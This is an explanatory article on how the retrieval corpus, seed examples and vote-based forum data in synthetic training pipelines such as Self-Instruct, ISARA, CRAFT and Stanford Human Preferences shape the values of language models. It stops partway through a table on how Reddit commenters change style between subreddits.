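# How the choice of retrieval corpus shapes the values in bootstrapped training data

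## Retrieval, seed examples and bootstrapped training data

A growing share of the text used to train large language models comes from other language models. Models that write without guidance tend to repeat themselves, so developers often search a large collection of existing documents or example answers, called the retrieval corpus, and keep the items that best match a query. A model, called the generator, then turns those items into new training examples. Most of the corpus usually comes from people who wrote for their own purposes, with their own ideas of what is sensible or decent, and a model trained on the new examples can pick up some of those ideas.

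Developers now do this on a large scale. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) describes a family of six open models whose pre-training data includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Of these, 3.18 trillion came from a process that retrieves web documents relevant to a question and has a model write a new text from them.

### How a language model is trained

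In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text such as web pages, code and scientific papers, and it picks up most of its knowledge there. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues next-token training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of example answers to prompts. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes SFT as shaping how the model responds more than teaching it new abilities. Preference optimisation usually follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, to train the model to favour the chosen one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs directly, while an older approach first trains a separate reward model to score answers and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the score.

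Text from a retrieval corpus can enter at any of these stages. Much of the early work focused on SFT, while the K2 Team used such text in pre-training. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities go further by training models in a single stage on a synthetic corpus called SYNTH, with no separate fine-tuning.

### Seeds and bootstrapping

SFT needs example answers, which are slow and expensive for people to write. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) generated most of theirs with the model they meant to train. They and their labmates started a pool with 175 handwritten tasks. At each step, the pipeline prompted GPT-3 to write new instructions by showing it eight from the pool, six written by people and two it had generated earlier. New instructions joined the pool unless their wording overlapped too much with an existing one. The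 team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples.

The 175 tasks are seed examples, which a model sees so that it generates more like them. The output is bootstrapped training data, in line with the paper's phrase "bootstrapping off their own generations". There are about 300 generated instructions for each seed, which is relevant to questions of value because a small group at one university picked all the seeds. The automatic filters checked wording, length, duplication and a list of keywords for things a text model cannot handle, such as images, so an instruction with an odd attitude built into it would have passed.

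Self-Instruct picks its seed examples at random, without any search, and relies on what GPT-3 already contains for everything else. Over the next two years, other groups replaced the random draw with retrieval or used web documents as source material. By 2026, the same idea had spread from fine-tuning sets of a few tens of thousands of examples to whole pre-training corpora.

### Similarity search

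The retriever searches the corpus using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces from texts. Texts about similar things get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever embeds the query, scores the corpus items against it and returns the few with the highest scores.

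The *K2-Horizon* pipeline uses a corpus of 994 million documents, which the team split into 4 billion passages of 128 tokens, embedding each passage as a list of 768 numbers. The initial queries came from Quora, a question-and-answer site, and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. A language model wrote five deeper follow-ups to each query, which gave about 6 million questions. The retriever fetched eight full documents for each question.

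In retrieval, "similar" mostly means "about the same thing". Two posts that argue for and against the same claim share most of their vocabulary, so *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) treats such pairs as the hard case for a retriever that has to tell the two sides apart. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) points to a line of research on this mismatch between similarity of topic and similarity of opinion. An ordinary retriever therefore does not guarantee any particular balance of opinion in what it returns.

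### Three ways into the training data

Pipelines differ in what they do with a retrieved item, and the difference affects how much of the original author survives.

A retrieved item can serve as a demonstration. In the ISARA method, described in *Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the generator sees a few retrieved questions with their answers and then answers a new question in the same manner. It picks up from the retrieved answers how long and how warm an answer should be and when to refuse, even if it repeats none of their words.

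A document from the corpus can also serve as the answer itself, with a model inventing an instruction to fit it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this with web text in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) scaled the idea up to pre-training in *FineInstructions*. They turned real user queries into about 18 million templates, matched the templates to documents by embedding, and required that at least 80 per cent of each answer be text excerpted from the document. The model therefore receives the document author's wording and judgements nearly intact. The invented instruction still matters a good deal, because it changes what the text is an example of. An angry post about a brother who never repaid a loan is a story when paired with "Write a personal story about a loan that went wrong", but advice when paired with "Should I lend my brother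 money?"

A retrieved item can also be raw material that the generator rewrites as something new. *CRAFT Your Dataset* (Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) turns web documents into task examples this way. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares rewrites of web pages as tutorials, tables, FAQs and maths problems. The K2 Team's templates cover 58 genres, from legal memoranda to documentary scripts, and 47 modes of reasoning. Such rewrites keep little of the source's wording, but they probably keep its facts and perhaps its framing.

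Real pipelines combine retrieval with seed examples. CRAFT, for instance, shows the generator hand-written seeds as demonstrations and has it rewrite retrieved documents, so the people who wrote the seeds and the people who wrote the documents both influence each training example.

### Value content and stance

Value content means the judgements in a text about what is good, acceptable or important, whether the author states them or only implies them. Researchers who want to measure it usually settle for something narrower. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, start from value-laden prompts, which call for a normative judgement and not just a fact: "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" is one, and "What is the current immigration rate?" is not. They then look at stance, the position that an answer takes on the topic, which they sort into support, neutral and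 oppose. A model's value on a topic is its average stance across many answers. The team put 50 questions on each topic to the model, collected five answers to every question, and computed a score for each stance *s*:

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{250}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P_{ij}(s)$$

Here *P<sub>ij</sub>*(*s*) is the probability that the model's *j*-th answer to question *i* takes stance *s*, as estimated by a classifier (in this case, GPT-4o). The result is three numbers that add up to one, for support, neutral and oppose. If a model scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on immigration, its answers mostly support it.

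That definition is clear and easy to apply, but it leaves out a lot. Suppose someone asks whether to lend 2,000 dollars to a brother who is behind on his rent. Here are four invented answers, each written in the style of a different kind of source.

- A forum: "Don't. I lent my sister money in 2019 and we still don't speak. If you can't afford to give it away, you can't afford to lend it. And why is his rent your problem?"
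- A textbook: "Loans between relatives seldom carry interest or collateral. Before lending, a household should compare the sum with its emergency savings and put a repayment schedule in writing."
- A curated safety dataset: "I'm sorry your brother is going through this. It's a personal decision, and there are good reasons on both sides. You may want to speak to a financial adviser before you decide."
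- A commercial web page: "Lending to family is stressful! With our five-minute personal loan, your brother gets his cash today and you keep your relationship. Check his rate now."

A stance classifier would probably mark the forum poster and the advertiser as opposed to the loan and the other two as neutral. These labels would not distinguish the poster's warning about betrayal from the advertiser's attempt to sell credit.

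The rest of the value content is implicit in which questions come up, whose advice counts and what tone passes for normal. The forum poster asks whether the brother's rent is any business of the lender's, and the textbook author asks about emergency savings, but nobody asks what happens to the brother if the answer is no. The advice comes from someone who had a bad experience, an impersonal rule for households, a professional or a vendor, and the tone ranges from blunt to apologetic. All four answers also omit a view that many families would find obvious, that one helps a brother without keeping track of the money, so a model trained only on these four would have no example of it.

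Some developers have run into implicit norms of this kind and set them deliberately. For 20 per cent of the queries in one part of SYNTH, the target answer is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. *It's All Training* explains that a corpus in which every question has a confident answer teaches the model always to answer. The model learns this from the selection of questions, though no single document recommends overconfidence.

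### From source to model

Researchers have mostly studied each stage between a forum post and a model's answer separately, whether the source, retrieval and filtering, rewriting, fine-tuning or the finished model. No known study changes only the retrieval corpus and then measures the resulting model's values. Niklaus and colleagues came close by applying the same rewriting strategies to four source datasets and training models from scratch on the results. But they scored those models on benchmarks of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics, and a change of corpus could shift a model's opinions without changing those scores.

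Bias in the source text depends on who writes it. People whose brothers repaid them have little reason to post about it, so a forum may overstate how often family loans go wrong. Editorial choices have a similar effect. The SYNTH corpus is generated mainly from 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's volunteers rank as vital, plus 8,698 more on law, medicine and chemistry. The pipeline takes every section of the top 10,000 vital articles but only the opening summaries of the rest, then amplifies each segment a hundredfold. A subject that the editors did not consider vital may be missing altogether.

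Retrieval and filtering determine which of the available texts get used. The index behind *K2-Horizon* contains only web documents from the better quality tiers, so a rude but honest thread about lending might never become searchable. If three in ten of the relevant indexed documents favour lending to family, a retriever that ignores stance would return an average of 2.4 such documents in every eight, the same proportion. A query like "how to say no to family who want money" would shift the mix towards refusal, because those are the words used by people who refuse.

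Rewriting can distort even a faithful sample. Suppose the generator is given eight independently drawn documents and writes up the majority view. A view held by three in ten authors would then be the majority in only about 6 per cent of the new texts, and would tie in another 14 per cent. The generator can also add patterns of its own. When the K2 Team had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, write programming tasks, 73 per cent of them ended with "Good luck!". The team removed the phrase, but an attitude is much harder to remove than a fixed string. Rewriting can also remove value content. The forum post on lending, recast as a table of pros and cons, loses its bitterness and perhaps its verdict.

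Fine-tuning turns the mix of values in the data into a tendency in the model, though not necessarily in the same proportions. Bhatia and colleagues tested this link directly, but they did not vary a retrieval corpus. They fine-tuned the same base models on two SFT datasets and got different stances. Then training on standard preference data changed those stances little, because the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. A developer who built preference pairs with a real contrast in values could reverse the corpus's influence at this stage.

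The finished model also retains what it learned in pre-training. Training on a few thousand examples about family loans may override what the model had already learned about families and money, or it may change only the model's answers to prompts that resemble the examples. Bhatia and colleagues study only the stages after pre-training and leave separating the two influences to future work.

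## How pipelines turn retrieved text into training examples

ISARA uses retrieved text as demonstrations, instruction backtranslation uses it as answers, and CRAFT uses it as raw material. These systems date from 2023 and 2024, and most of their models are tiny by 2026 standards, but newer pipelines still use many of the same steps. A source's norms can enter the training data at nearly every step, including some that look purely technical.

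### ISARA

Guo and colleagues designed ISARA to make a base model safer or more truthful using fewer than 100 example answers, with no written principles or reward model. The method starts with a pool of only these seed examples. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Draw a few question-answer pairs from the pool, show them to the model and have it write a new question of the same kind.
2. Embed the new question and retrieve the pairs in the pool whose questions are most similar.
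3. Show the model the retrieved pairs, followed by the new question, and have it write an answer.
4. After producing a full round of new pairs this way, filter them and add the survivors to the pool.
5. Fine-tune the model on the survivors and the seeds, and use the result for the next round.

For the safety experiments, the team took 64 seeds from one category of BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with labels for harm. They ran at most four rounds, each producing 512 new pairs. Each prompt held eight examples, one from each earlier round and the rest from the seeds, so at least half always came from the seeds. The prompts contained no instructions, so when the model answered a bigoted remark, it could draw only on those eight examples and its earlier training.

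The filter removed exact duplicates, answers that just repeated the question, anything under five words, and questions whose wording overlapped heavily with the examples in the prompt. If fewer than 154 of the 512 pairs (30 per cent) survived, the run ended. As in Self-Instruct, no rule dealt with attitude.

The seeds also count directly in the fine-tuning. In round *k*, the model minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k}\ell(x,y)\;+\;\frac{\gamma}{|D_0|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_0}\ell(x,y)$$

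where *D*<sub>0</sub> is the seed set, *D<sub>k</sub>* is the round's surviving pairs, and *ℓ*(*x*, *y*) measures how badly the model predicts the answer *y* to the question *x*. The team kept *γ* at 1, which gives the 64 seeds together the same weight as all the new pairs together. If 320 new pairs survive, each seed weighs five times as much as each new pair. The norms in the seeds can therefore enter through the questions, through the retrieved answers and again through the loss.

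The table below gives the percentage of answers a classifier marked as harmful, on 250 test questions per category. LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B are open base models from Meta. In the two columns for examples in the prompt, the base model was not fine-tuned.

| Category | Model | Base model | Random examples in prompt | Retrieved examples in prompt | SFT on seeds | ISARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | LLaMA-7B | 37.6 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
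| Discrimination | OPT-6.7B | 47.2 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 22.0 | 7.2 |
| Hate speech | LLaMA-7B | 18.8 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Hate speech | OPT-6.7B | 24.4 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 23.2 | 11.6 |
| Unethical behaviour | LLaMA-7B | 24.8 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| Unethical behaviour | OPT-6.7B | 24.0 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 7.7 |

On discrimination, LLaMA-7B gave harmful answers 37.6 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 9.2 per cent after SFT on the 64 seed examples, and 1.2 per cent with ISARA. Most of the drop therefore came from the seeds, and the rest came from the generated data. Training on one category also reduced harmful answers in the others.

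How much the retrieval step contributes is less clear. Retrieved examples beat random ones in only four of the six comparisons in the table, although Guo and colleagues describe them as consistently better. Each category has 250 questions, and the gaps range from one answer to ten. Retrieval helped more on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. With random examples, LLaMA-7B's answers were on average closer in wording to false reference answers than to true ones, and with retrieved examples they were closer to the true ones. This is plausibly because the right answer to a factual question depends on the topic, while almost any of the safety seeds shows how to push back on an offensive remark. The retriever's choice of examples matters little if all the examples in a pool share a norm.

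Repeating the loop mattered more. Averaged over the three categories, LLaMA-7B gave 14.9 per cent harmful answers after one round and 5.6 per cent after two, compared with 11.3 per cent after SFT on the seeds alone. Generating the same number of pairs, 1,024, in a single round gave 12.8 per cent. The second round probably helped because the model writing the training data had already picked up some of the seeds' manner. The first round can also increase harmful answers. OPT-350M, the smallest model tested, went from 29.5 per cent to 34.9 after one round before dropping to 22.1.

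A harm rate captures only part of what the model learned. One test message came from someone who had given a homeless man food that had been in the fridge for over a week. The base LLaMA-7B asked what the food was. After SFT on the seeds, the model called the gift very kind, and after ISARA it gave a short lecture on expiry dates and hand-washing. All three replies are harmless in any ordinary sense, but they differ in whether they comment on the kindness or the hygiene. The base and SFT models both opened with "It is important to remember" when they had retrieved examples in the prompt, and the ISARA versions used the phrase too, so it may well come from the seed answers.

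The classifier, Beaver-Dam-7B, was trained on BeaverTails labels, and the seeds also came from BeaverTails. The 1.2 per cent rate therefore partly reflects how closely the fine-tuned model matches that dataset's norms, and annotators with other norms might have marked the same answers differently. The experiment tests how a small curated pool affects a fine-tuned model's answers. ISARA retrieves only from its seeds and its own output, so it provides no evidence about what a retriever would bring in from an open corpus.

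### Instruction backtranslation

Instruction backtranslation samples pages from the open web instead of searching for them. Li and colleagues took 502,000 segments from ClueWeb, a large web crawl. Each segment was the text under one heading of a page, between 600 and 3,000 characters long. They dropped segments whose heading contained words typical of site navigation, such as "advertisement", "quick link" or "forum". They meant to remove clutter, but the rule also removed any genuine discussion under a heading containing "forum".

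The team then generated an instruction for each segment. They had 3,200 seed pairs from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They fine-tuned LLaMA on these pairs to predict the instruction from the answer, then ran it on the web segments. One segment came from the website of a company that offers sports coaching to people with disabilities. The model generated a question from a fictional business owner about what to include in materials for parents. The company's sales copy, including its favourable description of its own services, thus became an example of good advice.

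Many of the resulting pairs were poor, so another copy of LLaMA, fine-tuned on the seeds to answer instructions, rated each pair from 1 to 5. The developers' norms enter most openly in the rating prompt. Under its criteria, incomplete or off-topic answers got the lowest score, but so did controversial answers, promotional text, and anything that drew on personal experience or looked like a forum reply. A helpful and complete answer still got only a 3 if it read as though someone other than an AI assistant had written it. To get a 5, an answer had to look like the deliberate work of an expert assistant.

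Of the four invented answers about lending money to a brother, the forum post and the loan advertisement would both get a 1 under this prompt. The textbook passage might get a 3 or a 4, and the apologetic reply from the safety dataset would probably get the highest rating. Each rating is defensible as a judgement of quality. But only the forum poster had first-hand experience of a family loan that went wrong, and that experience counts as a defect under the prompt.

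After a second round of fine-tuning and rating, 41,821 pairs remained in the top band, about 8 per cent of the original segments. Li and colleagues found that the model improved steadily when they added more top-rated pairs, but did not improve when they added more unfiltered ones.

The filter was also quite inaccurate. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand. The rating model from the second round found only 44 per cent of the good ones, and 52 per cent of the pairs it selected were good. Plenty of text that the prompt was meant to exclude probably got through, including personal and opinionated writing. GPT-4 found 92 per cent of the good pairs, and about 88 per cent of its selections were good. A better rating model would therefore enforce the prompt's norms more thoroughly, and the personal writing that got through by accident in 2023 would be less likely to get through now.

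The team also marked the source of each training example, adding "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" to seed examples and "Answer with knowledge from web search" to web examples. On a set of 30 sensitive prompts, the finished model tended to give safer answers when the prompt included the seed sentence. This small test suggests that a model can learn different ways of answering from different sources and switch between them on a cue. A stance measured under one cue might therefore not hold under the other.

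Li and colleagues warned that web text could amplify bias in the model. They tested whether it could recognise biased statements. Its average accuracy rose from 50 to 60 per cent, but its accuracy on statements about gender fell from 50 to 45 per cent. As they point out, recognising bias does not make a model less likely to produce it. Their other tests measured helpfulness, knowledge and reasoning, so the effect of the opinions in ClueWeb on the model's opinions remains untested.

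Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* that a small seed set can pass its style and choice of topics on to everything a pipeline generates, so their method uses no seeds. It splits raw text into paragraphs and treats those with a question mark as questions and the rest as answers. A model then rewrites each paragraph as a clean question or a polished answer. Two copies of the model train each other. One writes answers to the questions, and the other learns to recover the original questions from those answers. For the answer paragraphs, the second copy writes questions and the first learns to recover the original answers.

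On general instruction data, this averaged 53.2 across four benchmarks, while the versions of backtranslation that used seeds averaged at most 50.8. Those scores show that a pipeline can do without seeds, but not that the result is less biased. The question-mark rule can itself favour some kinds of writer. The forum poster's paragraph on family loans ends with "And why is his rent your problem?", so the whole paragraph would count as a question, and the model would write its own answer. The advertisement contains no question mark, so the pipeline would use it as an answer.

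### CRAFT

CRAFT searches a large corpus for text that suits a particular task. The user supplies a few worked examples, and in the main experiments Ziegler and colleagues wrote 32 for each task. Each example contains a passage, an instruction about it and the desired output. The pipeline uses these few-shot examples as search queries as well as demonstrations, so whoever writes them also influences what it finds. For the medical task, the team based its examples on material from health sites such as Britain's NHS, the US National Institutes of Health and the Mayo Clinic. Pages that resemble mainstream medical advice would therefore tend to rank higher than patients' own accounts of the same illness.

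The corpus combines about 383 million documents from four collections. C4, a filtered crawl of the general web, supplies 362 million of them, or about 95 per cent. The rest come from English Wikipedia (10.5 million), the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange (9.5 million) and the how-to site WikiHow (190,000). The team narrowed the range of views before retrieval by using a version of C4 without "not safe for work" content and keeping only the top-voted answer to each Stack Exchange question. The pipeline therefore could not retrieve minority answers from that site.

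To save computation, the retriever works through the corpus in blocks of 350,000 documents and keeps the best-matching 5 per cent of each. This leaves about 19 million candidates. Each block can therefore contribute at most 17,500 documents, however relevant its contents are, which would limit a small specialist source stored in a single block.

The pipeline then picks its final documents by two rules, half by each. Under one rule, a document qualifies through its similarity to an individual few-shot example. Under the other, the retriever averages the embeddings of all the examples and looks for documents close to the average. If every embedding *f<sub>i</sub>* has length 1, the similarity between a document *d* and the average *f̄* of *n* examples is

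$$\cos(d,\bar f)=\frac{1}{\lVert\bar f\rVert}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d,f_i)$$

The factor in front is the same for every document, so this rule ranks documents by their average similarity to all the examples. Suppose a user writes eight recipes, seven of them Italian and one Ethiopian. If the individual searches share their half of the documents equally, the Ethiopian recipe brings in one-eighth of that half, or about 6 per cent of the total. The averaging rule will mostly find pages that resemble the Italian recipes and may add no Ethiopian ones, so a recipe that makes up an eighth of the examples could end up with about a sixteenth of the data. The averaging rule helps the pipeline stay on task, but it also favours whatever most of the examples have in common.

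Mistral 7B Instruct then turns each document into a training example. Its prompt contains three of the few-shot examples, chosen at random, followed by the document and a short instruction. Automatic checks remove outputs with broken formatting, missing parts or near-duplicate text, but, as in ISARA, they don't check the attitudes expressed in the outputs.

Some of the source's character survives this rewriting. The recipes in a standard human-made dataset were terse lists of steps, while CRAFT's recipes often had headings and detailed directions. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the difference to the cooking blogs the retriever found. The bloggers' style reached the training data through a generator meant to reformat the text, and their opinions about what counts as proper food could reach it the same way.

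Recipes were also the only one of the five tasks where more data made the model worse, which the team traced to the training examples. For a sample of the instructions, a larger model compared CRAFT's answers with answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. It preferred CRAFT's about 40 per cent of the time in the sets of 100 and 500 examples, but only 30 per cent of the time in the set of 25,000. Retrieval seemed to find less relevant pages as it went further down the ranking. One instruction in the data simply asked for a dish made from a well-stocked pantry, freezer and fridge. Another combined salad greens with a scoop of ice cream, perhaps because the source page contained several recipes.

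Distance from the seed examples may not fully explain the decline, because Ziegler and colleagues saw a similar one with Self-Instruct, which retrieves nothing. Distance still matters for checking values. A developer who reviews the first few hundred training examples sees those made from the documents closest to the seeds, and documents further down the ranking may contain quite different attitudes.

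With enough data, it made little difference who wrote the few-shot examples. The CRAFT team compared their own examples with ones from existing datasets and ones written by a model. At 25,000 training examples, the results were close on most tasks and varied by only about one percentage point on commonsense and medical questions. This might mean that the corpus and the generator matter more than the few-shot examples at scale. But CRAFT's evaluation measures only multiple-choice accuracy and win rates for written answers. The finding may not carry over to values, because two models can get the same score on a medical exam and still give different answers about when a patient should refuse treatment.

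### Who writes the answer in newer pipelines

The web-based pipelines of 2025 rely much more on the generator. In *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that web pages make poor answers because they contain irrelevant material and are not written the way users like. Their method, Web Reconstruction, has a model write every answer and uses no seeds or similarity search.

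Two-thirds of the examples treat the page as part of the instruction. A model writes a request to rewrite the page, or a section of it, and then carries out the request. For the forum thread about family loans, the request might be to turn it into a balanced checklist. Developers often train a model only on the answers in their data, as Li and colleagues did. The trained model would then receive the angry post as input but learn to produce only the checklist.

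For the remaining third, a model guesses what question the page could answer, as in backtranslation, answers it from its own knowledge, and then uses the page to revise the answer. The order matters because the draft already takes a position before the model uses the human author's text to revise it. If the draft is cautious about lending money to relatives, the revision may add a fact or two from the page but keep the same advice.

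Jiang and colleagues also ran backtranslation on the same web data with the same generator, Llama 3 70B Instruct. A small model trained on the backtranslated pairs won 5 per cent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model judges answers against those of a reference model. The same small model won 25 per cent when trained on Web Reconstruction data. The judge may partly favour prose that resembles its own, but developers choose methods by scores like these, so they have a reason to replace the human author's answer.

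A further test suggests that these benchmarks depend little on what the page contributes. The team skipped the revision step, so the model's unaided draft became the final answer in this third of the data. The AlpacaEval score fell from 34.2 to 31.6, while the score on a test of following precise instructions rose slightly, from 43.6 to 44.7. A developer watching only these scores would hardly notice that the answers no longer drew on a human perspective.

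In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use web pages mainly to produce better questions. To build their SynthQuestions dataset, they collected 1.92 million real conversations with chatbots, removed duplicates and noise, and had a model score the users' instructions on seven criteria of difficulty. The 29,000 instructions with full marks became the seeds. For each seed, the pipeline ran a Google search on its key concepts and kept the top result. A model then described who might have read that page and why they would ask the question.

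These cases served as demonstrations for the reverse process. The pipeline took pages from FineWeb, a large web corpus, along with some mathematics and code. For each text, a model generated a user, a motive and then an instruction. From a page about thyroid tests, for instance, it generated a medical researcher who wanted to design a better test. The choice of user can determine whose interests the question serves. For the thread about family loans, the model could generate a worried lender or a brother about to lose his flat, and the two would ask different things about the same page.

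Another difficulty filter then discarded instructions that met fewer than three of the seven criteria, which include specificity, problem-solving and technical accuracy. The team kept the highest-scoring remaining instructions on each topic, a million in total. The filter suits the goal of building a more capable model, but a plain question such as "Should I lend my brother money?" would probably score badly, so everyday moral questions could become rare in the data without anyone deciding to exclude them.

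SynthQuestions also tested whether retrieving demonstrations by similarity helps. In one comparison, it generated 100,000 instructions without web pages, using either similar or random demonstrations. On AlpacaEval 2, the resulting models scored 10.9 with similar demonstrations and 10.6 with random ones, against 15.6 for the full method with web pages. Together with the mixed results from ISARA, this suggests that the choice of documents usually matters more than the choice of demonstrations, at least for general ability.

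Pipelines from 2026 differ in how much human-written text they keep. The K2 Team's generator rewrites everything, while FineInstructions keeps most of the original wording, so a change of corpus would presumably affect FineInstructions more.

Jiang and colleagues varied the corpus while keeping the method the same. They started with only general web pages, then added other kinds of document one at a time, in equal parts. The table shows the resulting models' scores on a benchmark for each specialist subject.

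| Source documents | Mathematics | Code | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web | 22.5 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 29.0 |
| + mathematics | 28.1 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 29.8 |
| + code | 27.1 | 51.4 | 46.8 | 29.3 |
| + medicine | 26.2 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| + finance | 25.4 | 48.2 | 45.6 | 30.2 |

Each subject's score peaked when its own documents were added. The scores for mathematics, code and medicine then fell as later additions diluted those documents. The source documents clearly affected the model, even though another model wrote all the answers. The benchmarks cover skills and knowledge, so they cannot show whether opinions follow the same pattern. Researchers could test that with the same design by, for example, replacing parenting forums with parenting manuals and then testing the model's opinions.

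## Norms carried by forum posts and votes

A forum thread is already structured like alignment data. The post can serve as a prompt, a comment as an example answer for SFT, and the votes on two comments as a preference between them. This data costs developers little and comes from people with real problems. It also reflects the members' views on which problems are worth raising and which answers deserve approval. Researchers have mostly studied those views in the forums themselves and have rarely trained a model on forum data and then measured its values.

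### How a thread becomes a preference pair

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a widely used dataset that Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, contains 385,563 preferences from 18 subreddits (topic-based communities on Reddit). Each preference consists of a post, two comments that reply directly to it, and a label for the comment that Reddit users preferred. The label comes from the comments' scores, calculated as upvotes minus downvotes, plus one.

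Scores alone would mislead, because an early comment has more time to collect votes. The team therefore used a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. Suppose someone asks r/legaladvice how to recover 2,000 dollars they lent to a brother without a contract, and three people reply:

| Invented comment | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Text him and ask when he plans to repay you. His reply is your evidence." | 9:00 | 40 |
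| "Congratulations, you now own a 2,000-dollar brother." | 9:20 | 310 |
| "A spoken loan can still be a contract, but you'd have to show it wasn't a gift." | 11:00 | 55 |

The joke and the legal explanation were both posted after the practical advice and outscored it, so each forms a pair with it. They don't form a pair with each other, because the joke was posted earlier and had more time to collect votes. The practical advice counts as the worse answer in both pairs, so a model trained on the pair with the joke learns to prefer the joke to the advice.

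A post needs a score of at least 10 to enter SHP, and a comment at least 2, so even the "worse" answers won some approval. A model trained on SHP sees answers that readers liked a little less, but none that they voted down. The Stanford team warn that the data is unsuitable for teaching a model to avoid harm, because they did not design it to include toxic comments.

They also chose communities where members value helpful replies with some objective basis, rather than those based entirely on personal experience. Two forums on cooking and baking supply a quarter of the preferences, and r/AskEngineers another 16 per cent. Philosophy accounts for 3 per cent and social science for less than 1. The main exception is r/changemyview, which supplies 11 per cent and where people defend an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Within each subreddit, the team started with the 1,000 top-scoring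 posts and used Reddit's search to find 25 similar posts for each. The popular posts thus served much the same purpose as the few-shot examples in CRAFT.

### What votes measure

The Stanford team intend the label to reflect helpfulness, but people upvote for many reasons. In one of the team's example pairs, someone wants to separate ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds. One commenter suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose, and the other muses about how raspberry stains fade from a dress. The team don't give the label for this pair, but either comment could plausibly have won, the first for its usefulness or the second for its charm.

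The timing rule removes the head start but not the influence of early votes. Scores are public, and a comment that already has a high score tends to attract more upvotes, so a few early voters can influence the result. Posting time also matters. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which of two comments had the higher net vote in 45 subreddits. Adding posting times to a basic model raised its accuracy from 80.9 to 83.7 per cent.

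A vote can also express agreement, especially where the comments are opinions, and it comes from whoever visits the forum. According to the Stanford team, a model trained to predict votes in a cooking forum does poorly in a forum about cars. Some of this is due to the change of subject, but some may be due to differences in what the members like.

In *Human or Synthetic*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on SHP, applying SFT to the preferred comments and then DPO to the pairs. Another model judged their answers against reference answers from a set of helpful assistant conversations. In all three model families, training on SHP made the answers worse than the base model's. The answers improved with more training data from HelpSteer3, for which annotators compared assistant answers under written guidelines.

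Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the votes are a noisy sign of quality and that the judge rates answers written like forum comments lower. Restricting the topics and filtering by score did not close the gap. The experiment tests the fine-tuning link only for helpfulness, so it doesn't show whether the SHP models picked up Reddit's values. The result gives developers a reason to have a generator rewrite forum comments before training on them, which could change the values the comments express as well as their style.

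### Communities reward different behaviour

Forums on the same subject can differ a good deal in what their members approve of. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied six norms (politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and verbosity) in 13 subreddits on gender, politics, science and finance.

A sarcastic comment may win votes for its point rather than its style, so comparing popular and unpopular comments would not isolate the effect of style. The team therefore had Llama 3 8B rewrite real comments at five levels of a single norm, such as from very toxic to very supportive, while keeping the meaning. One model measured how far each rewrite had moved along that norm, and another, trained on past votes in the subreddit, predicted the score of each version. In the paper's illustration, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted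 score from 2 to 5, so the team attributes the three extra points to formality.

These are predictions about comments that nobody posted, and the vote predictor picked the higher-scoring of two real comments only 73.9 per cent of the time. Still, the broad patterns fit what the communities say about themselves. In the political subreddits, formal and neutral comments did about equally well, while casual ones did much worse. Members of r/askscience, which bans jokes, favoured serious and supportive comments. Members of r/shittyaskscience, a parody of that forum, had a weaker preference for supportive comments. A retriever that searches by topic could easily return threads from both.

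Park and colleagues also followed people who commented in two related subreddits. The table gives the average change in their comments when they moved from one to the other.

| Move | Politeness | Supportiveness | Sarcasm | Humour | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/wallstreetbets to r/stocks | +0.084 | +0.092 | −0.044 | −0.062 | +0.131 |
| r/wallstreetbets to r/pennystocks | +0.091 | +0.094 | −0.023 | −0.084 | +0.063 |
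| r/wallstreetbets to r/wallstreetbetsnew | −0.003 | +0.013 | +0.003 | +0.005 | +0.018 |
| r/askwomen to r/askmen | −0.015 | −0.022 | +0.026 | +0.036 | +0.004 |
| r/republican to r/democrats | +0.026 | +0.016 | +0.036 | +0.018 | −0.008 |

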